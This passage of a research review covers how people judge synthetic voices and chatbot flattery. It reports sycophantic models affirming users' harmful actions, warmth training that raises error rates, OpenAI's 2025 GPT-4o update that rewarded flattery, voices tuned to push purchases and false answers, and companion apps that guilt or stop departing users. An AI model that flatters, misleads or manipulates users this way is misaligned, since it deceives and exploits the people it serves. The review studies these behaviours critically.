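Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, asked 180 listeners in the UK how trustworthy 12 speakers sounded. Each speaker said three short sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." Six speakers were commercial synthetic voices on their default settings. The other six were people, who recorded the sentences once in their ordinary voice and once while trying to sound trustworthy.

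Listeners rated the synthetic voices about 0.9 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people speaking normally. When the people tried to sound trustworthy, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .35). The paper's abstract states that the people then sounded more trustworthy than the synthetic voices, but this was true only of the White speakers. Overall, the default synthetic voices did about as well as people who were making an effort, possibly because companies had already chosen and tuned the voices to sound pleasant.

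Faster and higher voices sounded more trustworthy, which resembles the pattern for sincere-sounding compliments. But jitter and shimmer made voices sound less trustworthy, even though Fan and Liu found that they were associated with naturalness. If both findings hold, a designer could make a voice more trustworthy by giving it less jitter and shimmer than a human voice, but it would sound less realistic. I would not put much weight on the acoustic results, though, because they come from only 54 recordings, and the human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own computers.

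People may also trust a voice more if it resembles their own. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred artificial agents that shared their accent or ethnicity, and found them more credible and engaging. In their own experiment, however, White, Black and South Asian listeners had similar preferences, and sharing the speaker's ethnicity made no significant difference. Voices can also be alike in pitch, pace and quality, and none of these results shows what would happen if an operator copied those features of a user's voice, which cloning software now makes cheap to try.

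### Tones made to order

People tend to speak more slowly when they want to be polite. Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, tested whether synthetic voices do the same. They had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices each read a 105-word introduction ten times with an instruction to be polite and formal, and ten times with an instruction to be casual and informal. All 11 Google voices and eight of the OpenAI voices were significantly slower in the polite version. The other three OpenAI voices were also slower, but not significantly. One Google voice averaged 48 seconds when polite and 33 when casual.

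The instructions didn't mention speed, so the systems had probably learned to slow down when speaking politely from the human speech used to train them. Listeners in the experiment by Fish and colleagues heard slower compliments as less sincere, so an operator who asks for a polite voice might get one whose compliments sound like attempts to spare the user's feelings. However, Rabin and colleagues only measured the recordings and did not play them to listeners.

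The nearest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment on sarcasm by Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*. They chose 24 short English sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic, and generated each in a single synthetic voice at two speeds, two loudness levels and two levels of pitch variation. Sixty-six listeners rated how sarcastic the sentences sounded on a five-point scale, and louder versions scored about 0.3 points higher. Speed made no significant difference, although the slow versions were more than 50% longer than the fast ones.

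This may be consistent with the finding about compliments, because a sarcastic speaker wants the listener to notice that she doesn't mean what she says, while a friend telling a white lie wants to hide it. Loudness may help signal open insincerity but be little use for detecting hidden insincerity. Listeners also agreed very little about which sentences sounded sarcastic, so the effect of loudness shows up mainly in averages.

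Designers can also copy a tone from real speech. *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (2025) reports that synthetic speech scored 3.7 to 3.8 for sarcasm when its prosody followed examples of real sarcastic utterances, compared with 2.6 for a version that relied directly on a general-purpose language model. The same approach might work with recordings of sincere praise, in which case synthetic compliments would sound sincere regardless of what they praised.

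Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, examined what a commercial operator might gain by choosing the right tone. They had synthetic female voices speak Mandarin in five manners: authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant. Thirty-six people then used the voices for shopping, where the aim was to sell products or discourage returns, and for getting answers to questions, where the aim was to get people to accept false information.

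An authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing the target answer from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the share choosing the target product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at moderate intensity, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. Participants often didn't notice that the voice was influencing them.

These effects are far larger than the five-percentage-point gain that Van Zant and Berger found for a persuasive human voice. The study had only 36 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. One of the tactics was to emphasize a particular option, and people may pick an option that stands out even if they don't trust the voice more. The largest increases came from authority, so they are better evidence about confident voices than about warm ones.

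### Kind words in the wrong tone

Someone who says "I'm so sorry to hear that" in a cheerful voice sounds insincere. Voice assistants can easily make this mistake because many of them convert the user's speech to text, which removes the user's tone, then generate a written reply and read it aloud. Newer speech models process the sound directly, which should help them respond to tone.

*VocalBench-zh* (2025), a set of tests for Mandarin speech models, separately scored the words and the tone of replies to emotional users. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as empathetic for some of the systems.

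| System | Words | Tone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 96.4 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 95.8 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| VocalNet-ML | 66.4 | 45.9 | 31.4 |
| Text-based chain of separate programs | 97.6 | 41.1 | 40.5 |

Qwen3-Omni combined kind words with an unsuitable tone in almost 59% of its replies (98.8 minus 40.0). No system reached 60% on tone. Larger models tended to produce better words, but their tone was no better.

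An automated judge produced these scores, and it may not rate tone as people do. When Li and colleagues asked an AI model to rate the same sarcastic sentences as their human listeners, the model relied mainly on speed, while the people relied on loudness. The automated judge's average ratings for tone fell between 2.9 and 3.2 for every system, which could mean that the voices were equally mediocre or that the judge did not distinguish well between them.

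In *HumDial-EIBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ten human listeners rated tone and AI models rated the words. Among eight systems replying in Chinese, Doubao-realtime scored highest for tone (3.79 out of 5) but among the lowest for words. GPT-4o-audio scored highest for words and lowest for tone (3.23). In English, though, Gemini-2.5-flash came first for tone and second for words.

The same tests suggest one reason for the mismatch. Wang and colleagues had people say sentences in a tone that contradicted the words, and asked the systems to choose the speaker's real emotion from four options. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 88% of the time in Chinese when the words and tone agreed, but only 22% when they conflicted, slightly worse than guessing. It tended to choose the emotion that the words expressed. A system that misses the sadness in a user's "I'm fine" is unlikely to answer in a suitable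 tone.

Developers were still working on the problem in 2026. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026), the competition that supplied many of Wang and colleagues' recordings, also scored empathetic words and tone separately. In August, *EmoS* (2026) said that part of its core challenge was producing a reply that fits the user's emotion "in both content and tone". But Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-audio and Gemini-2.5-flash, which are well behind the models available in late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

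A mismatch between words and tone may reveal what a human speaker really feels, but in a synthetic voice it is more likely to come from the way the system turns text into sound. A user who hears a cheerful "I'm so sorry" learns something about the speech software but very little about the operator's aims. If the next version gets the tone right, it will sound more sincere, even if nothing else about the system has changed.

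### The missing compliment test

No published experiment appears to have repeated the compliment test by Fish and colleagues with synthetic speech, and existing results don't clearly predict the outcome. Synthetic voices convey emotion a little less clearly than people do, which might make sincere and insincere compliments harder to tell apart. It is also unclear whether slow synthetic speech would sound insincere.

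A simple version would generate the 16 compliments twice in the same voice, once with an instruction to sound delighted and once to sound like someone hiding her dislike. That would show whether listeners use the same cues for synthetic speech as for human speech, but not whether the cues are valid, because the system would be following an instruction about tone both times.

To test whether vocal cues are valid in synthetic voices, researchers could have a talking chatbot score many poems in writing and then praise each one aloud to its author, using the same words for every poem. If listeners could tell from the voice alone which poems had scored low, the chatbot's tone would carry some information about its assessment.

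## Experiments with chatbots: when users notice flattery and what it does to trust

Most people type to chatbots and read the replies, so they have no tone of voice to go on. They have to judge from the words, and from what they know about chatbots, whether praise or agreement means anything. Experiments have tested whether flattery makes people trust a chatbot more and, more recently, whether it changes their decisions.

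### An early flatterer

Research on flattery by computers long predates today's chatbots. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a game in which a computer tried to guess an animal. One group received praise that they had reason to think was sincere, another knew that the computer would praise them whatever they did, and a third received plain feedback. People who knew the praise was empty still felt better and liked the computer more than those who got plain feedback. They reacted much like those who thought the praise was sincere.

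The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between sincere praise and flattery. But it suggests that people can enjoy a machine's praise while knowing it is empty. Similarly, in Chan and Sengupta's experiments, a store's flattery still influenced people days after they had discounted it. A modern chatbot's praise is harder to dismiss because it refers to what the user has just written.

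### Praise and agreement pulled apart

Sycophantic chatbots usually praise users and shift toward their opinions. Sun and Wang (2026) separated these two behaviors in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They chose driverless cars as a topic because people were fairly evenly split on it, and asked 224 American adults to discuss it with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The conversations lasted about six minutes on average.

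Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview and then asked for the user's opinion. The adapting versions then gave only arguments for the user's side, while the consistent versions kept giving both sides. Half of each kind also praised the user, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half used a neutral, professional style.

Participants then rated whether the replies seemed artificial or insincere, and whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7.

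| | Adapted to the user's view | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also praised the user, but more authentic if it didn't. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly cue without question, but that two together make them question the chatbot's motives. In the terms used earlier, the combination triggers persuasion knowledge. One man who got both praise and agreement called the chatbot "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man.

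When a chatbot adopts a user's view without praising the user, it can seem to have been persuaded by a good argument. A 26-year-old man thought his neutral chatbot had agreed with him because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". His points may have been good, but the chatbot would have agreed with bad ones too. A user can't tell this from one conversation and would have to start another and argue the opposite view to find out.

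In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but that it is much harder to detect when a chatbot quietly changes its opinion. The experiment doesn't quite establish the second claim, because users may notice the change and approve of it. One participant wrote that it was "totally fine for an AI to adjust" if the user had valid arguments.

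### How firm the result is

The interaction between praise and adapting explained only about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity and was barely statistically significant (p = .033). Judging by the reported standard errors, neither of the two underlying differences would be significant by itself. The difference of 0.48 among chatbots that praised is about 1.7 standard errors, and the difference of 0.38 among those that didn't is about 1.3. Another experiment of the same size could easily fail to find the interaction.

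It is also unclear how much users noticed the praise. They rated the praising chatbots 4.97 on qualities such as being complimentary, warm and polite, and the neutral ones 4.81. In a pretest with 98 people, the gap was more than four times as large. Sun and Wang report the smaller gap as significant (p = .012), but it is only about one standard error, which is hard to reconcile with that p-value. Users noticed the adapting somewhat more. They rated adapting chatbots 4.58 for changing their opinions to match the user's, and consistent ones 4.01.

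Praise reversed people's reaction to agreement, which is odd if they barely noticed the praise. Perhaps they did notice it, but the questions about warmth and politeness were too broad to show this. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral chatbots also wrote more formally, and users may have been responding to that.

The evidence about trust is more indirect. Sun and Wang estimated how much of the effect on trust ran through perceived authenticity, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so someone who trusted the chatbot for another reason might also have rated it as authentic. Praise also gave users a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56), and they felt less irritated and defensive when the chatbot adapted. Both effects were associated with some forms of trust, so the same flattery may have raised trust in one way while lowering it in another.

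### Judging someone else's chatbot

People have little trouble spotting strong sycophancy when they read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-statement questionnaire to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems. In one sample, 291 people each read a conversation about a moral or personal question. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. On average, readers rated the flattering chatbots 4.09 for sycophancy on a five-point scale and the challenging ones 2.70.

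The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings follow two normal curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 88% of them correctly. In a second sample of 295 people reading other conversations, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations, which gives about 78% by the same calculation. Both figures are far above the usual 54% for detecting lies.

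But the readers had an easier task, because three of the eight statements are about whether the chatbot supported, questioned or disagreed with the user, which readers can judge without considering whether it was sincere. Rehani and colleagues also tried statements about sincerity and naturalness, but dropped them because the answers related inconsistently to the rest. Recognizing sycophancy may therefore be a different skill from recognizing insincerity. The readers were also judging flattery directed at someone else, and people tend to judge flatterers more kindly when they are flattered themselves.

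The statements fall into three groups, which had different relationships with trust. The table shows the correlations.

| What readers saw in the chatbot | Trust, first sample | Trust, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed to grovel, but not if it agreed with everything. They even tended to find an uncritically agreeable chatbot more empathetic. Similarly, Sun and Wang found that agreement increased a chatbot's perceived authenticity more when it came without praise. A company could apparently remove the most embarrassing compliments from its chatbot, keep the agreement and the enthusiasm, and lose no trust. These are only correlations, though, and a reader who distrusted a chatbot for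 another reason might have been quicker to call its compliments excessive.

### Five degrees of support

Sycophancy can be a matter of degree, and an experiment with only two kinds of chatbot can miss an effect that peaks between them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) compared replies that were critical of the user's view, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or glorifying. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts, half from work and half from private life, and rated replies to them.

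Readers saw more sycophancy as the chatbot's replies became more supportive, with an especially clear jump between mild support and strong approval. Trust was higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but it fell as the replies became more flattering. Ratings of the chatbot's competence followed the same pattern.

Mildly supportive replies also usually seemed warmest, even compared with gushing ones. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. Someone who has fallen out with her sister may take support as kindness even if she can see that it is extravagant.

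Yu and Rau also had ten current language models answer 20 real descriptions of conflicts. Other AI models rated the replies as more sycophantic on personal conflicts than on work conflicts. If people would agree with those ratings, chatbots flatter users more about personal conflicts, where users may mind it less.

The five kinds of reply differed in both tone and substance. A glorifying reply uses warmer language and also sides completely with the user, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced trust. The replies also came from a language model instructed to produce each kind, and ordinary chatbots may flatter more subtly.

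### Being told you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how flattery affects the person who receives it. They first measured how often 11 leading language models affirmed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

This figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also affirmed 51% of actions described on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The human rate for those posts was zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed 47% of statements about deception, illegality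 and other harmful behaviour.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these approaches. The table shows ratings after affirming replies minus ratings after critical ones, on a seven-point scale.

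| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Yet people trusted the affirming chatbots more, by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, and were more willing to use them again.

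The first experiment gave some participants advice in a warm, human-like style and others the same kind of advice in a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. However, affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm. This result fits Sun and Wang's finding about praise and agreement, but it too was only just significant.

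In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought less of the reply and its source, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. This differs from the prediction of vigilance theory that people will discount flattery from a source they trust less.

All these effects are differences between affirming and critical replies. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as affirming. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed the comparison model to be critical but polite. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing.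 For the real conflicts, nobody can say which participants should have apologized, because the chatbot was given only one side.

The experiments also measured people's reactions after one conversation. Lujain Ibrahim, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has since helped run trials in which people discussed personal dilemmas with sycophantic AI over several weeks. She told Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that the conversations made participants feel good at the time, but they reported being less satisfied with their contact with other people as the weeks went on.

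### What users know

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the paper by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them. In the part of his remark that Fortune (2026) quotes, he said they don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Myra Cheng, however, said in Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026) that people are sometimes unaware of the sycophancy itself.

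Both could be right, because people may know that chatbots generally flatter users and still think the one they are talking to is being fair. Participants in the experiments often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, affirmation also had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Persuasion knowledge helps only if people apply it to the reply they are reading, and they have little reason to do so when the reply agrees with them.

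The effect on users' judgment is even harder for them to notice. A woman who feels sure, after talking to a chatbot, that she was right doesn't know how she would have felt after a more critical reply. The researchers can see the difference only because they compared groups. She may also have felt fairly sure beforehand, in which case her final opinion won't seem new to her.

The main results don't show whether people who recognized the flattery were less affected by it. Researchers could ask participants after the chat how flattering the chatbot was and how much it changed their minds. If those who called it flattering were as convinced they were right as the others who received affirmation, that would support Jurafsky's view. Researchers could also compare participants' estimates of how much the chatbot changed their minds with the difference between the groups.

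### Flattering advice compared with none

People might make better decisions with a flattering chatbot than with no adviser, if it also gives them useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this by including decisions made without a chat. About 1,500 American adults each faced ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately or talked to an ordinary or an extra-sycophantic chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

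The ordinary chatbot was clearly biased toward users, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting their initial leaning. If users had taken those considerations at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. In an accompanying survey, 82% of 249 researchers predicted this outcome.

The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

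Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the benefit. Its considerations then supported the user 77% of the time, and the gap was almost the same as with no chat. So sycophancy pushed people toward what they already wanted to do, but with the ordinary chatbot, other information outweighed this effect. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

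Conlon and Schwardmann think users may expect a certain amount of slant and correct for it. A simplified version of their argument uses the task of dividing $3 with a stranger. Suppose a chatbot's unslanted advice would be to give $1.00, but it moves the figure by an amount b toward whatever the user is leaning to. If the user is leaning toward giving more and corrects for an expected slant of b̂, she arrives at

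corrected advice = unslanted advice + (b − b̂)

If a slant of $0.40 raises the chatbot's recommendation from $1.00 to $1.40, a user who expects that slant subtracts it and recovers the original $1.00. If the slant grows to $0.70 and she still subtracts only $0.40, she ends up at $1.30. This would explain why an ordinary chatbot could help people while an extra-sycophantic one helped less.

Users can correct for a chatbot's flattery only if its advice still varies with the facts. If it calls every poem wonderful, its praise can't help them judge whether a particular poem is good. But if it gives 60% supporting arguments and 40% opposing ones, they still have opposing arguments to consider.

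There is limited evidence that people make this correction. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, as one would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount. But frequent users may just be better at getting useful information from a chatbot. The tasks also involved little personal pride. A person asking how to estimate a tax bill probably wants the correct figure more than praise for her guess, but when she asks whether she was unfair to her sister, she may want reassurance more than an accurate answer.

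### Why trust rises in one experiment and falls in another

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants preferred affirming chatbots. Much of the disagreement could come from what each experiment compared.

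| Experiment | Comparison | Which people trusted or liked more |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirmation or criticism | Affirmation |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra sycophancy | Ordinary, slightly |
| Yu and Rau | Five degrees of support | Neutral or mildly supportive replies |

If trust is highest around mild support, people could prefer an affirming chatbot to a critic and an ordinary chatbot to a more extreme flatterer, and the two results would not conflict. A company trying to maximize trust should then make its chatbot somewhat agreeable, but not as sycophantic as possible.

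Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that companies already do this. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several in use in September 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but none was as slanted as the extra-sycophantic chatbot. There was no significant upward trend after 2024.

The curve is still a guess, because the experiments used different topics and measured different things. Yu and Rau's participants read about conflicts, while 800 of Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed their own. People may accept more flattery in their own conversations, which would move the peak toward stronger praise. An experiment could check this by testing all five of Yu and Rau's levels in live chats about users' own conflicts.

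### Whether a warmer answer is a better one

How people respond to a chatbot's warmth is a separate question from whether warmth is a valid cue to anything useful, such as whether the answer is correct. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained each of five language models on friendlier versions of real chatbot replies. They instructed the program that rewrote these replies to keep the meaning and facts the same, so they were not deliberately training the models to flatter people or make mistakes.

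They then asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In the paper's headline result, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The average increase was smaller on plain questions, at 7.4 points, but it grew when users expressed sadness or stated a false belief.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
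|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical analyses, so the small differences among the last three don't mean much. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model corrected the user and said that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said that many people believe he escaped.

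Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models were more likely to give a wrong answer in conversation, but they hadn't generally become less capable. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost some general knowledge.

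One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns to write like a supportive friend may also learn to contradict upset users less often. That would explain why sadness widened the gap, but the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

Suppose an ordinary chatbot gives wrong answers 20% of the time and its warm version 27.4%, and a user is equally likely to meet either. Before she knows which she has, the chance of a wrong answer is 23.7%. Learning that it is the warm version raises that chance to 27.4%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. By this rough estimate, warmth would be weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so a user who took it as a sign of reliability would trust the answer more when she should trust it slightly less.

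This applies only to two versions of the same model. Someone choosing between a warm chatbot from one company and a cold one from another would also need to consider how good the underlying models are, which could easily matter more. The experiment also didn't test whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are less accurate than its cooler ones, so a user who notices that today's reply is friendlier than yesterday's has no particular reason to trust it less.

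Ibrahim concludes that warmth "isn't a signal of reliability" and that developers should take more care when they train a chatbot's personality. She told Dolan that she doesn't think the lesson is "warmth is bad", or that people should ask for colder chatbots. The results give some support to that caution. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm, without further training, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently than it did with training. The researchers also don't claim that every way of making a chatbot warmer would make it less accurate.

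## Observation of systems in use: flattery, companions and scams

Ibrahim and her colleagues made models warmer in an experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering when 500 million people were using it each week.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see problems with the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and was even supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

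OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, a model writes replies and several reward signals score them, for example on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update changed several things at once, including the addition of a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

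OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change in them could matter. Suppose a model can respond to a weak business plan with honesty or flattery. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

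OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the version because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

Test users liked a version of GPT‑4o that the public was complaining about within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who rates a single reply can't tell whether a worse idea would have earned the same praise. After the release, people could compare the new version with the old one, and their own conversations with other people's. But OpenAI did not say what share of users noticed the flattery or minded it, so the complaints could have come from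 a minority.

In the same statement, OpenAI called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". People normally use "disingenuous" for someone who knows better, and OpenAI's technical account doesn't establish that GPT-4o did.

### How users test for flattery

Some users check a chatbot's praise quite systematically. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that about 54,000 people wrote on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025.

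Many users had learned to distrust stock phrases such as "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others ran small experiments. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some users pretended to be somebody else. Others asked the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot.

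Proposing bad ideas is a good test for flattery if the user also proposes some good ones, since a chatbot that criticized everything would be as uninformative as one that praised everything. Changing the slant of a question can expose the quiet agreement that made a chatbot seem more authentic in Sun and Wang's experiment. Comparing two chatbots is less conclusive, because the second may also flatter or may just be harsher.

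Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concerns. Another 8% or so were about custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. Some who liked it were lonely or had been through trauma, and said ChatGPT's constant affirmation had helped them. One compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended to therapists.

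These percentages are rough because the researchers got them by matching words against lists. This method can miss sarcasm, and it can't reliably separate happy words about the flattery from happy words about something else in the post. The difference between 9.96% and 9.46% therefore means very little.

People who post on Reddit are also not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to start a discussion about flattery, so the study can show how people detect flattery but can't measure how often they miss it. One user had felt sure for some time that a project would succeed because of ChatGPT's repeated assurances, then found out about the flattery and lost all motivation to continue.

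### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or conversation with a character. Some earn more when users stay longer, so they would gain from keeping a user who says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did so after long conversations.

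De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six apps reply to a goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. Two of them judged 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by their criteria, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellbeing and produced none.

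The "real farewells" mentioned in the paper's abstract were sent by software acting as a user after a short chat, so the results show what the apps do by default at that stage. Long-term users may get different replies. The criteria were also fairly broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say out of politeness. Without those replies, the rate would still be at least 24%.

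The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults only read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
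|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14x", is for the number of messages people sent after the promise of one more thing. The ratio is large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The gain was about three messages and 82 seconds. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so the replies did not overcome anyone's own decision to leave.

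The chatbot's promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious. It worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it didn't depend on knowing the chatbot for long. The other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay out of enjoyment. Guilt made no measurable difference either, even when the chatbot begged, though one short conversation may be too little for guilt to develop.

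Many people were being polite, as we would expect from the computers-as-social-actors thesis. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% included a courteous answer, and in three quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

People who only read the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. Begging and refusing to let go made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the promise of one more thing did not. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are "actually not very good at detecting" manipulation of this last kind. His own data suggest that they do detect it to some extent but don't hold it against the app.

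However, these readers were onlookers, and onlookers tend to judge flatterers more harshly than recipients do. The experiment with live conversations measured people's self-reported curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment, but not whether they felt manipulated. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, says that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent. If that finding is sound, noticing the tactic gives users some protection, whereas noticing a store's flattery gave people little in Chan and Sengupta's experiments.

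### Heavy use and dependence

Staying an extra minute after saying goodbye does little harm on its own. A more serious concern is that warm systems could make people dependent on them over months, but most of the evidence for this is correlational.

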